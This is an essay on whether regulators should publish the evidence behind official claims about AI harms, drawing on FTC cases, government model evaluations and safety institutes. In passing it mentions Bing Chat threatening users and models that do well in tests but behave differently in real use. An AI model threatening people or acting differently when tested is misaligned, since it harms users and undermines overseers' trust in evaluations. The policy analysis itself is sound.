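# Should regulators disclose the evidence behind their claims about AI harms?

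## Regulators' claims about AI harms and the evidence behind them

Governments now make official claims about the harm that particular AI systems do, for example that a chatbot endangers teenagers or that a face-matching system flags innocent shoppers as thieves. Regulators publish long analyses to support some of these claims, but for others they publish only a sentence or two, and the public has to take the rest on trust. How much of the evidence regulators should release, and to whom, is disputed in AI policy. "Regulator" here means any public body that makes official claims about AI harms, including agencies that can fine or sue, ministries, and government institutes that test AI models but cannot punish anyone.

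On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The companies had given their warnings privately, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). A bank or hospital deciding whether to do the same could not examine the discoveries for itself.

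### Five kinds of official claim

In the encryption announcement, officials gave a general warning about a danger and accused nobody. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave a milder warning in a blog post, *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025). They wrote that AI could enable fraud, impersonation, commercial surveillance and illegal discrimination, and reminded companies that existing law applied to them. A warning like this creates no new legal duty and is easy to withdraw. Gizmodo reported that the FTC took the post off its website in August 2025, which did not change the law.

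In a research report, a regulator makes claims about how a technology or market works, based on a study. The FTC can order companies to answer questions for such a study without accusing any of them of breaking the law. According to the FTC's summary of its AI work from 2021 to 2025, the agency has studied surveillance pricing (using people's data to set individual prices) and large cloud companies' investments in AI developers. It published the results of both studies in redacted form. No one is fined because of a research report, but legislators may cite it and investigators may later build on it.

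An accusation against a named company is a more serious matter because, although it carries no penalty, the company may start losing customers and investors the same day, long before any court hears the case. On January 16, 2025, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, to the Justice Department. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the commission wrote that its investigation had uncovered "reason to believe" that Snap was violating the law or about to, and mentioned alleged "risks and harms to young users". It does not usually make referrals public, but said that doing so here was in the public interest. It gave no further detail of the alleged harm, according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025), and a Snap spokesperson replied that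 the agency "lacks concrete evidence". The complaint was not public, as the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) noted, so outsiders could not check the charge or the denial.

When an agency writes a rule, it uses its claim about harm to justify binding a whole industry. The FTC's ban on fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, applies even to companies the agency has never investigated. A mistake in the evidence for a rule therefore affects far more businesses than a mistake in one complaint, and it can affect them for years.

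An order restricting a product applies to one company and can end a line of business. The FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition after alleging that the technology had wrongly tagged shoppers, particularly women and people of color, as shoplifters. It also banned NGL Labs from offering anonymous messaging apps to minors, over allegedly false claims that the company's AI filtered out cyberbullying. In its public complaint against Rite Aid, the FTC alleged that the company had no procedure for tracking how often its matches were wrong. The FTC released much less about Snap, though even the Rite Aid complaint contains only allegations, without the proof behind them.

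Regulators can also reuse an allegation as an example in a general warning, as FTC staff did when they put the Rite Aid allegations first in their warning about AI and consumers. A reader who traces an official warning back to its basis may therefore find an accusation, and still need to find out what supports it.

### The four layers of evidence

The evidence for any of these claims has four layers. The *finding* is the conclusion, the *method* is how the regulator reached it, the *data* are the results or records it analysed, and the *source material* is the documents or model access that others supplied.

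Suppose an agency announces that a software vendor's hiring tool rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, having found that it turned down 70% of applicants over 50 and 50% of everyone else. The vendor would object to the release of even this finding, since clients may cancel their contracts before it can respond. Employers who use the tool might object too, because rejected applicants could sue them.

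The method covers which applications the agency counted, how it established people's ages, and whether it compared similar applicants. The last point can change what the finding means. Suppose the agency looked at 10,000 applications, 4,000 from people over 50 and 6,000 from younger people, and the tool rejects 80% of applicants for senior posts and 40% of applicants for junior posts, whatever their age. If 3,000 of the older applicants wanted senior posts, the tool rejects 2,400 of them and 400 of the other 1,000, or 70% overall. If only 1,500 of the younger applicants wanted senior posts, it rejects 1,200 of them and 1,800 of the other 4,500, or 50% overall. The 20-point gap is real, but the tool treats both age groups identically within each type of post. Someone who sees only the finding cannot tell this situation from one in which the tool marks people down for being old.

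The vendor has a good reason to want the agency to release its method, because the vendor could then check it for mistakes. The agency's own investigators are more likely to object. A vendor that knows exactly which comparison the agency runs could adjust its tool to pass that comparison without fixing the underlying problem.

The data are the 10,000 records, each with an age, a type of job and a result. A statistician could use them to rerun the analysis and try other comparisons. The applicants have the most to lose if the data are disclosed, because even without a name, a record that combines age, town and job history may identify someone who perhaps never told their current employer that they were looking for another job.

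The source material might include the vendor's code and internal test results, the employers' files, a working login to the tool, and emails from a former employee who reported the problem. The vendor would call the code and tests confidential business information. The former employee could fear for her career. The agency worries that if it discloses this material, the next vendor will hand over less.

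So a demand that the agency "release the evidence" is ambiguous. The agency could keep every individual record private and publish only its method and a table of totals by age and type of post, and readers could still see that the gap disappears within each type.

### Who receives the evidence

What "disclose" means also depends on who receives the evidence. For the public, it means publication, which nobody can reverse. Freedom-of-information laws generally require public bodies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has nine exemptions. The group Protect Democracy used a FOIA request and a lawsuit to obtain 132 pages of records about an unpublished government framework for evaluating AI models, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

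For the accused company, disclosure means enough detail to answer the charge. The hiring vendor needs to know, before the agency imposes a penalty, which applications the agency counted. It has much less need for the former employee's name. Some laws give a company facing a possible penalty the right to see the authority's evidence. Lawyers call this right access to the file, and it does not make the file public.

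A court needs enough evidence to decide whether the agency is right. Judges can read sensitive records in private, or seal them so that the parties can see them but the public cannot. Legislators need to find out whether the agency is doing its work well and whether the law needs changing. A closed briefing may be enough, but those who attend may not be free to repeat what they heard.

Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who opposed the agency's complaint against Snap, called its legal theory wrong and unconstitutional. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, Ferguson (2025) added that he could not release a detailed analysis of the complaint's problems while it remained non-public, so the public could see neither the complaint nor his full criticism of it.

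A regulator could also disclose its evidence to vetted experts. For a claim based on 10,000 records, a statistician might sign a confidentiality agreement, study the records on the agency's computers, and publish only a verdict on whether the analysis is sound. The public then learns more than before, but it has to trust the statistician as well as the agency.

### Model evaluations and AI safety institutes

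The hiring case involves records of what a system has already done to people. Governments also produce evidence by testing AI models directly, often before public release. These structured tests, called model evaluations, measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists several techniques. Testers may give a model a fixed set of questions and score the answers automatically. They may ask experts to attack its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. They may also measure whether people complete a harmful task better with the model than with a search engine, or give the model tools such as a web browser and test what it can do on its own.

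In one of its early evaluations, the institute tested for bias in career advice. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers, changed details such as the parents' occupations, and counted how often a model recommended each career. For a teenager with affluent parents and an interest in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time.

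The four layers apply here too. The finding is the pair of percentages, the data are the profiles and the model's answers, and the source material is the access to the model, which a company may have granted privately. The method is largely what testers call the protocol. This includes the choice of test items, the format of the prompts, and how testers query the model and score its output, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

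These details matter because readers can learn little from a score alone. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in which questions the testers picked, runs from 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87 may be no better. A regulator that announced only the two scores would imply a ranking that the evidence doesn't support, even though both scores were correct.

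Unlike ordinary records, evaluations can also lose their value when published. If the questions appear online, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and high scores then mean little. Testers call this contamination. *Under the radar?* (2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute study that drew on interviews with 16 experts, compares it to seeing the exam paper before the exam and suggests that regulators could keep some test details confidential. It also found that evaluations alone cannot establish that a model is safe, since a model that does well in a test may behave differently in real use. Outsiders therefore have reason to want to know exactly what a government tested before they rely on its verdict.

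Much of this testing falls to AI safety institutes, government bodies that specialise in advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the original British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers. The British one, now the UK AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before and after release. It wrote in 2024 that it was "not a regulator" and that companies remained responsible for their own release decisions. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It gets $10 million a year and in 2026 stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News'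 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The institutes differ from an agency like the FTC mostly in leverage. The FTC can demand documents from an unwilling company and then seek an order against it, while an institute that relies on voluntary agreements has to keep companies willing to let it in. Araujo and colleagues thought that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked tougher enforcement later. The European Union's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. An institute that publishes may lose access to the next model, whereas an enforcement agency is more likely to damage a case in progress or harm a company that later turns out to have done nothing wrong.

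### Three views and what divides them

Supporters of publication by default say a regulator should publish the evidence behind its claims unless it can show that doing so would cause a specific harm. Supporters of confidentiality say a regulator should normally announce its conclusion but keep its analysis private, to protect investigations, company secrets and public security. Supporters of layered disclosure say the public, vetted reviewers, courts and the company concerned should each get a different level of detail.

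People can hold parts of more than one view. For example, ISED's guidance recommends that evaluators maximize transparency by default but give governments and developers some details that the public does not see. Much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence could in principle settle some of it.

Do outsiders who get the method and the data find errors that the regulator missed? If they rarely do, publication by default loses one of its main benefits. Does early disclosure let companies hide evidence or prepare excuses? How much is a company harmed when it cannot see the case against it? Do companies share less with regulators that publish? This last question matters most for the institutes, which often cannot force anyone to share information.

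It is also unclear how much a regulator can reveal about a model evaluation without helping attackers or spoiling the test. In its guidance, ISED says the right amount to withhold is an open question, but that evaluators must keep back a large share of the test questions to reduce contamination substantially. The success of layered disclosure depends on whether a few vetted reviewers can catch the mistakes that a wider public would have caught, and whether anyone else will believe them.

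## The case for publishing the evidence by default

Supporters of publication by default accept exceptions, such as the names of job applicants or instructions for making a weapon, but they want the regulator to justify each one. Much of the public argument comes from environmental policy. Andrew Wheeler, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that Americans had "a right to know about EPA's regulations and their scientific underpinnings" (EPA, 2021).

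There are at least four arguments for such a right. Someone can accept one and reject the others, and the arguments don't all support publishing the same things.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

The oldest argument for disclosure is about power. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *On Publicity*, called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and thought a regular government should not make it the normal practice. He allowed exceptions, such as when openness would help an enemy or needlessly hurt innocent people.

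Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test is a thought experiment about an ideal, rational public, and that officials can pass it without publishing anything. Police cannot announce the date of a surprise raid on the mafia, but that hardly makes the raid unjust. Similarly, an agency could openly defend a general rule about when it withholds documents and still withhold them.

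So Kant's test alone does little to support publishing the evidence by default. Supporters need something like the philosopher David Luban's claim, quoted in the encyclopedia, that the best way to get policies that could survive publicity is to make publicity more likely. That claim is about how officials behave, and it could be false.

In the twentieth century John Rawls revived the subject with his idea of public reason. He held that officials who use state power should justify it with reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept. Rawls had constitutional questions and basic justice in mind, so applying his idea to a complaint about a chatbot stretches it. But part of it still applies, because a company that has to withdraw a product and the people who use that product cannot accept or reject a reason they have not been shown.

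Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, disagreed with Kant and thought that some acts might be right only if they stayed secret. An occasional lie may do good, for instance, but people would lie far too often if moralists said so publicly. An official who exaggerated a risk to make people careful could reason the same way, since the exaggeration would stop working once the public knew about it. Supporters of publication want to rule out this reasoning.

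This argument is mostly moral, but it depends on two factual claims, that people outside the agency can follow its reasons and that officials reason better when they expect readers. It supports publishing the finding and an outline of the method. The FTC could probably have met the demand in the Snap case by publishing its complaint, without releasing Snap's internal documents. The government's framework for evaluating AI models, which Protect Democracy had to sue to see, is also mainly a statement of reasons.

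### Errors that outsiders could find

A regulator can explain its reasons clearly and still be wrong. EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), a rule about the science behind the agency's decisions, argues at length for letting outsiders check that science. The agency quoted a group of scientists who had written that "Transparency is superior to trust," and it said that experts who have the data can look for errors, try other assumptions and see how much the uncertainty matters.

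*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from AI. OpenAI tested its o3 model on questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so a reader might have concluded that o3 was no better at this kind of work. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling and could no longer separate the two models.

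OpenAI had said which format it used, so a careful reader of the method could have suspected the problem, but SecureBio needed the questions and access to both models to confirm it. The example comes from a company's report, but a government institute could easily make the same choice, and a false finding of "no improvement" from a government might reassure more people.

Outsiders may also want to see where a regulator's evidence came from. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US policymakers, discusses the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. If a regulator publishes its sources, a rival or a university researcher can notice that it relied heavily on one side. Relying too heavily on companies' evidence would often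 make a harm look smaller than it is, so publication can also strengthen the case against a company.

This argument assumes that skilled outsiders will spend time on the evidence and find mistakes that the regulator's own reviewers missed. Some commenters on the EPA's rule doubted this, and said there was little sign of a widespread problem with reanalysing the studies behind environmental policy. Reed and colleagues are more hopeful about AI. They say that companies already share many details with government institutes, but a wider pool of reviewers could still help a lot because the science of evaluation is young and testers sometimes work under severe time pressure.

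This argument requires more disclosure than the one about public power, because the agency would have to publish its method and usually some of its data. A table of totals would be enough for the hiring tool, but if the agency had mismeasured people's ages, outsiders would need the individual records to find the error.

### Enough detail to act on

Suppose a health regulator warns that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines, and a hospital's patients ask it 5,000 such questions a month. The warning is true whether one answer in ten is dangerous or one in 10,000. At one in ten, patients get 500 dangerous answers a month, and the hospital should probably block the chatbot today. At one in 10,000, they get about one every two months, and patients who lose the chatbot might turn to something worse.

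The hospital also needs to know the conditions of the test, because all the dangerous answers may have come from an old version of the model, or from questions in a language that few of the hospital's patients speak. A foreign government that wants to repeat the test needs the same details.

Even an exact score can be hard to use without a comparison. Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model compared its results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, according to Reed and colleagues. When they added scores from human experts, the model outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This gave readers a much better idea of what the model could do than knowing only that Gemini was improving.

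The US government has accepted part of this argument. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, President Trump's May 2025 executive order, requires agencies to publish the data and analyses behind scientific information that will have a "clear and substantial effect" on important public policies or private sector decisions. The duty depends on whether others will rely on the information. The order also requires agency staff to communicate how uncertain their results are.

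Publishing the details helps only if the people who get them use them and have an alternative to the product. Few parents will read a confidence interval, though a hospital's purchasing staff or a journalist might. These readers need a more detailed finding and a description of the test conditions, but not individual records or source code. When testers keep their questions private to avoid contamination, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example to show whether the test requires a model to recall facts or to plan.

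The argument for publishing by default is weaker when the useful detail is itself dangerous. A bank responding to the December 2026 encryption warning would want to know exactly which algorithms have the weakness, but a thief could use the same information to attack the bank.

### The standard for advertisers

Regulators already demand evidence from companies that make claims about AI. Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim when it makes the claim. The FTC can act if the company lacked that basis when the advertisement ran, even if later tests support the claim.

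The doctrine goes back to a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, and the FTC restated it in a 1984 policy statement. How much evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the type of product, the damage a false claim could do, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, for example by writing "tests show", must have at least that much.

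The FTC lists requiring companies to substantiate claims about AI safety, bias and efficacy among its achievements from 2021 to 2025. In a related case, it alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, lacked adequate support for advertising its product as free of racial and gender bias. Supporters of publication argue that a regulator should likewise need good tests before it says that the software is biased, because customers may act on that statement too.

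The parallel with advertisers does not prove that regulators must publish their evidence, however. An advertiser must have evidence and show it to the FTC on demand, but it can usually keep that evidence from the public. The same rule would only require a regulator to have its evidence ready before it speaks and to show it to an independent checker. Supporters of publication can answer that the public may often be the only checker available. A court will eventually examine an accusation if the agency sues, but general warnings and research reports rarely reach a judge.

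*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a stricter standard for AI developers. It says that developers who use evaluations to argue that a model is safe should publish and justify their assumptions, provided that doing so is safe. One such assumption is that the testers drew out everything the model can do. A government institute relies on the same assumption when it announces that a model cannot help with a biological attack. When an institute announces a harm, it relies more on the assumption that its test resembles the way people really use the model. In either case, it could publish the assumption without releasing any data.

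Companies often fall short of such standards. Reed and colleagues compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with a checklist for describing chemical and biological tests. None of the reports included an example question or specified concretely which results would have disproved its conclusions.

The factual premise is that official claims influence customers much as advertisements do, and that regulators sometimes make them without enough evidence. But an advertiser profits from a false claim, while a regulator that waits for better tests may leave people exposed to a real danger. This is a good reason to let a regulator issue a tentative warning on weaker evidence than it would need for an accusation, as long as it admits that the evidence is weak.

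### How a duty to publish can block action

A company that wants to avoid regulation can exploit any demand for evidence. It can call the published data inadequate, ask for more, and insist that the regulator do nothing in the meantime.

This worry is central to a dispute about "evidence-based" AI policy. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make major policy commitments. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get. They argue that companies choose what to disclose and that some harms are much harder to measure than others. A government that waits for evidence may therefore depend on the companies it is supposed to regulate to provide it. Microsoft, for example, never published a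 report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023.

Casper and colleagues also point out that in 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that opponents of climate policy later made similar appeals. They add that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a fair reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which would produce more evidence.

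Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to adopt rules sooner when they make developers test their models and document the results. One of their 15 proposals is to give the public a redacted version of this documentation and the authorities the full version. So they object to a high bar for action and want more disclosure, at least from companies.

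The EPA's 2021 rule on dose-response data shows how a demand for openness can become a barrier to using evidence. Such data record how much harm people suffer at different levels of exposure to a pollutant. In 2020 the agency had considered using only those key studies whose data outsiders could check, either publicly or through restricted access. The milder final rule required the agency to give such studies "greater consideration".

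Even so, the rule could have changed what the agency concluded. For example, a study linking air pollution to heart disease using thousands of patients' medical records would have counted for less if the researchers couldn't share those records, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the study. The Environmental Defense Fund, which sued over the rule, made this objection in *EPA Wipes Trump-Era Censored Science Rule from the Books*, noting that medical privacy laws may forbid releasing such data. The EPA had told critics that the rule excluded no study outright and allowed exemptions. A similar rule for AI would probably reduce the weight given to evidence from teenagers' private conversations with chatbots, which is some of the most relevant evidence about harm to teenagers.

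The rule lasted less than a month. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) vacated it on February 1, 2021, cancelling its legal effect. The court had concluded that the rule went beyond internal procedure, but the EPA had relied only on its power to manage its internal affairs. After a change of administration, the EPA asked the court to vacate the rule, and the plaintiffs did not object. No judge ruled on whether favouring studies with open data was a good idea.

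### Publishing what a regulator already has

Supporters of publication by default can reply that a duty to publish existing evidence is different from a duty to wait for more. The EPA's rule contained both kinds of provision. It gave some studies more weight, but it also required the agency to identify the science behind a major regulation and publish it, as far as practicable, when it proposed the regulation. An agency with only one small study could have published that study and proceeded with the regulation, and everyone would have seen how little evidence it had.

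The 2025 executive order sets a similar limit, since its publication duty covers information "within the agency's possession". The duty also need not stop regulators from acting as a precaution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence-based policy can draw on simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical predictions as well as observed harms. A regulator that acts on a forecast would publish the forecast and its assumptions.

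The reply is sound in principle, but officials can put both duties in one document. The same executive order tells agencies not to rely on "overly precautionary assumptions" unless the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent. That restricts what an agency may conclude, and publishing more data would not satisfy it. In *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the administration uses the order's language to choose which science to dismiss. It cites a March 2026 proposal to weaken limits on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, in which the EPA appealed to "gold standard science". However, EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) does not list a revival of the 2021 data rule among the 11 activities it describes between August 2025 and January 2026.

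A duty to publish only existing evidence would still take time to meet. Staff have to remove personal details, and a company may go to court to stop a release. For an urgent danger, the law could let a regulator issue its warning first and publish the evidence by a fixed date. It is harder to prevent a regulator with weak evidence from staying silent to avoid embarrassment. Silence may be right when the alternative is a poorly supported accusation against a named company, but it could harm the public when people need an early warning.

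Even the officials who wrote these publication duties allowed secrecy in enforcement. The EPA's rule did not apply to enforcement, and the 2025 order exempts the risk models that agencies use to guide enforcement or choose targets. According to the Justice Department's *New Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”*, agencies must also keep protecting classified information, personal privacy and confidential business information.

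## The case for keeping the evidence confidential

Supporters of confidentiality think that the exceptions for enforcement and company secrets cover most of a regulator's work, so a regulator should keep its analysis to itself unless it has a good reason to release it. A regulator that wrongly keeps a document secret can release it next year, whereas one that wrongly publishes a company's source code or a witness's name cannot take it back. (The difference is smaller if people go on using a dangerous product in the meantime.)

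Behind this position are five arguments, which protect different parts of the evidence and expire at different times.

### Frankness in drafts

Bull warns in *Rationalizing Transparency Laws* that forced openness before a decision pushes the real discussion into back channels. Suppose an analyst studying the hiring tool writes in a draft that the age gap may disappear once the agency separates senior and junior posts. Her manager needs to know this, but if she expects the vendor's lawyers to read the draft, she may raise the doubt only in conversation, or not at all, and the agency may then announce a false finding.

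American law accepts this reasoning, most clearly in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Fish and Wildlife Service et al. v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021). The EPA had proposed a rule on industrial plants' cooling water intakes, which can trap and kill fish. Two wildlife agencies had to advise whether the rule would jeopardize protected species. In December 2013 their staff drafted opinions concluding that it would, but senior officials wanted more work done and never sent the drafts. The EPA then changed the rule significantly, and the agencies concluded that the new version was unlikely to harm any protected species. When the Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the drafts, the court ruled by seven votes to two that the agencies could withhold them. The court said officials "will not communicate candidly among themselves" if each remark might become front-page news. It added that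 agencies cannot use this protection to withhold documents that embody a final decision.

Sunstein (2016) draws a similar line in *Output Transparency vs. Input Transparency*. He thinks agencies should publish far more of their outputs, such as findings and risk assessments, but he is cautious about inputs, meaning who said what to whom inside the government. The Cato Institute's *Transparency & Its Discontents* raises the objection that the same data can be an output when an agency collects it and an input when the agency uses it to write a rule. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave a rough answer in 2021, when it held that agencies must generally disclose factual information even when it sits among internal deliberations. So the need for frank discussion is a reason to withhold draft findings and arguments about method, but it gives a regulator hardly any reason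 to withhold the final finding, the method it settled on, or the data.

Supporters disagree about how long drafts should stay private. The UK's Independent Commission on Freedom of Information wrote in 2016 that making a decision does not in itself reduce officials' need for a "safe space", although other things may. This makes some sense, since an analyst who knows that her draft will come out on the day of the announcement will probably write as guardedly as if it were coming out earlier. But when British appeal bodies overruled refusals to release such documents, they generally did so because the material was old or unlikely to do harm.

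The evidence that publicity makes officials less frank is mixed. Until 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates believed staff erased the tapes of their meetings. Then the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for future meetings. Greenspan had feared that publicity would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members discussed before and after the change, and found that meetings became more scripted and less interactive.

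To separate the effect of publicity from changes in the economy, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones, who had less need to build a reputation. The newer members cited more numbers and raised more topics in the discussion of the economy, which they could prepare for. In the less rehearsed debate on strategy, they interjected less and used less dissenting language. Greenspan was partly right, but the newer members also gained influence over what their colleagues discussed, and the researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

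In Britain, the constitutional scholar Robert Hazell reported on about 120 interviews about government and freedom of information. According to the UK government's *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell* (2015), ministers strongly believed that the law had a chilling effect, but Hazell had found no strong evidence of one. Democratic Audit's *Disruptive or beneficial?* went further, calling the effect a myth and attributing worse records to email and mobile phones. Interviews could miss some of the effect, though, because an official who decides not to write a memo leaves no document as evidence.

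In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen makes a more ambitious version of the argument, which could apply to final results too. The philosopher Onora O'Neill had argued that experts under public scrutiny hide their real reasons and invent presentable ones. Nguyen thinks scrutiny can also change what experts do, because they stick to choices that outsiders can understand. For example, the website Charity Navigator long rated charities mainly on how little they spent on overhead. Donors could easily understand this measure, but it pushed charities to run with too few staff. An AI tester might similarly ignore a worrying observation about a model because it doesn't fit into a score. This is a good reason to let testers follow their hunches, but a much weaker reason to let an agency accuse a company based on a hunch it cannot explain.

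### Secrets that competitors could use

A vendor of hiring software might spend three years learning which parts of a job history predict good work, and a rival with its code could copy the results in an afternoon. If a regulator obtains that code and publishes it, the vendor loses its advantage even if the investigation clears the company. Other companies may then be slower to cooperate with regulators.

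EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection has no fixed term, but it ends when any condition is no longer met, which may happen quickly in a field where rivals soon work out each other's techniques.

This argument mainly covers source material, plus any part of the method or data that would let a rival reconstruct it. It justifies withholding these from competitors, and therefore from the public, but not from the regulator. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a practising lawyer, accepts that publication carries real risks of reverse engineering and competitive harm, but he does not think those risks justify refusing to show material to an authority that must keep it confidential.

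In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) argue that trade secrecy is only a conditional right even against the public, since EU law permits disclosure when another law requires it or when it protects a legitimate interest. They rely partly on a 2025 case about credit scoring, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot defeat a request for an explanation simply by calling its method secret. An authority or a court has to weigh the interests case by case. Margoni and King want the same approach for AI, where the company would have to prove that the information is secret and the authority would have to record its reasons. They read Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, as allowing this, while Gauci thinks the article favours companies.

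They also doubt that much of the training data behind large AI models would qualify as a trade secret. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, so its use is hard to present as secret. A developer's method for choosing sources might qualify, as might a private set of annotated medical images. European courts routinely reject claims as vague as "all company information". But a large company may still gain from making such a claim, because defeating it usually takes a lawsuit against a better-informed opponent.

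The argument applies less easily to the regulator's own finding. The vendor would benefit from hiding that its tool rejects 70% of older applicants, but a competitor could not use that number to build anything.

### Investigations and attackers

An investigator who publishes too early may lose evidence. A company that learns which emails the agency wants could delete them, and a witness who has read everyone else's account may adjust his own. These risks can justify hiding all the evidence, and even the investigation itself, from the company and anyone who might warn it. The justification weakens once the regulator publicly accuses the company, and it ends when the case closes. An agency that still wants secrecy after that needs another reason, such as an informant's safety or a test it plans to use again. Even while the case is open, the agency has to explain why it needs secrecy. *Court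 opinion issued July 12, 2021* (Blutstein, 2021) reports that a US trial court in *Reporters Committee v. FBI* found the FBI had not sufficiently explained why an exemption for investigations covered its records on Cliven Bundy.

A regulator that publishes its evidence cannot tell which readers are attackers. The details that would help an attacker, such as the exact prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, are usually a small part of the method and data. Publishing a prompt does little harm once the company has blocked it, which may take only days, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. The regulator can often publish its finding at once, as the NSA did with its encryption warning.

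### Half-finished analyses

Suppose a regulator runs a quick test on 100 chatbots, ten of which are dangerous. The test catches nine of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags nine of the 90 safe ones, so half of the 18 chatbots on the regulator's list are safe. A longer test might clear the safe ones, but if the government publishes the list first, customers may abandon those chatbots before the correction. This is a reason to keep the finding itself confidential from everyone, including customers and investors, until the regulator has finished checking.

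Waiting also does harm, because people go on using nine dangerous chatbots. And an unfinished analysis may be right. The Sierra Club argued that the wildlife agencies' drafts had led the EPA to change its rule. If so, the drafts contained an effective warning. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that only legal consequences, not practical effects, can make a document final.

The argument is about when a regulator should speak. Once it has named a product, withholding the analysis no longer protects the company, because customers hear the accusation but cannot tell how preliminary the evidence is. Snap was in roughly this position after the FTC announced its referral.

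### Overseers in place of the public

Supporters of confidentiality argue that a regulator with secret evidence can still be held to account, because other people can check the evidence on the public's behalf. Antonin Scalia, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, made this case in 1982. In *The Freedom of Information Act Has No Clothes*, he called FOIA "part of the basic weaponry of modern regulatory war". *Executive Secrecy* (Sullivan, 2023) recounts that Scalia thought it romantic to treat "do-it-yourself oversight" by the public and the press as the first line of defence against an arbitrary government. Legislators can question officials, inspectors general (agencies' internal watchdogs) can demand files, and judges can read documents in private, so all of them may see more than a journalist with a redacted copy.

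The dispute behind the D.C. Circuit's 2021 ruling, over FBI agents who posed as journalists during undercover work, gives this argument some support. An inspector general with a legal right to the FBI's help examined the practice, and the FBI eventually banned it unless senior officials approved. But Congress, newspapers and the public had also been pressing for change, which they could do only because they knew about the practice.

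Overseers also need people who understand the technology. Congressional committees have 33% fewer staff than in 1994, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*, and Congress has closed its Office of Technology Assessment. In 2025, the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, said the agency had tripled its science and technology capacity since 2019, according to MeriTalk. But GAO plans for 3,210 staff overall in fiscal 2027, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

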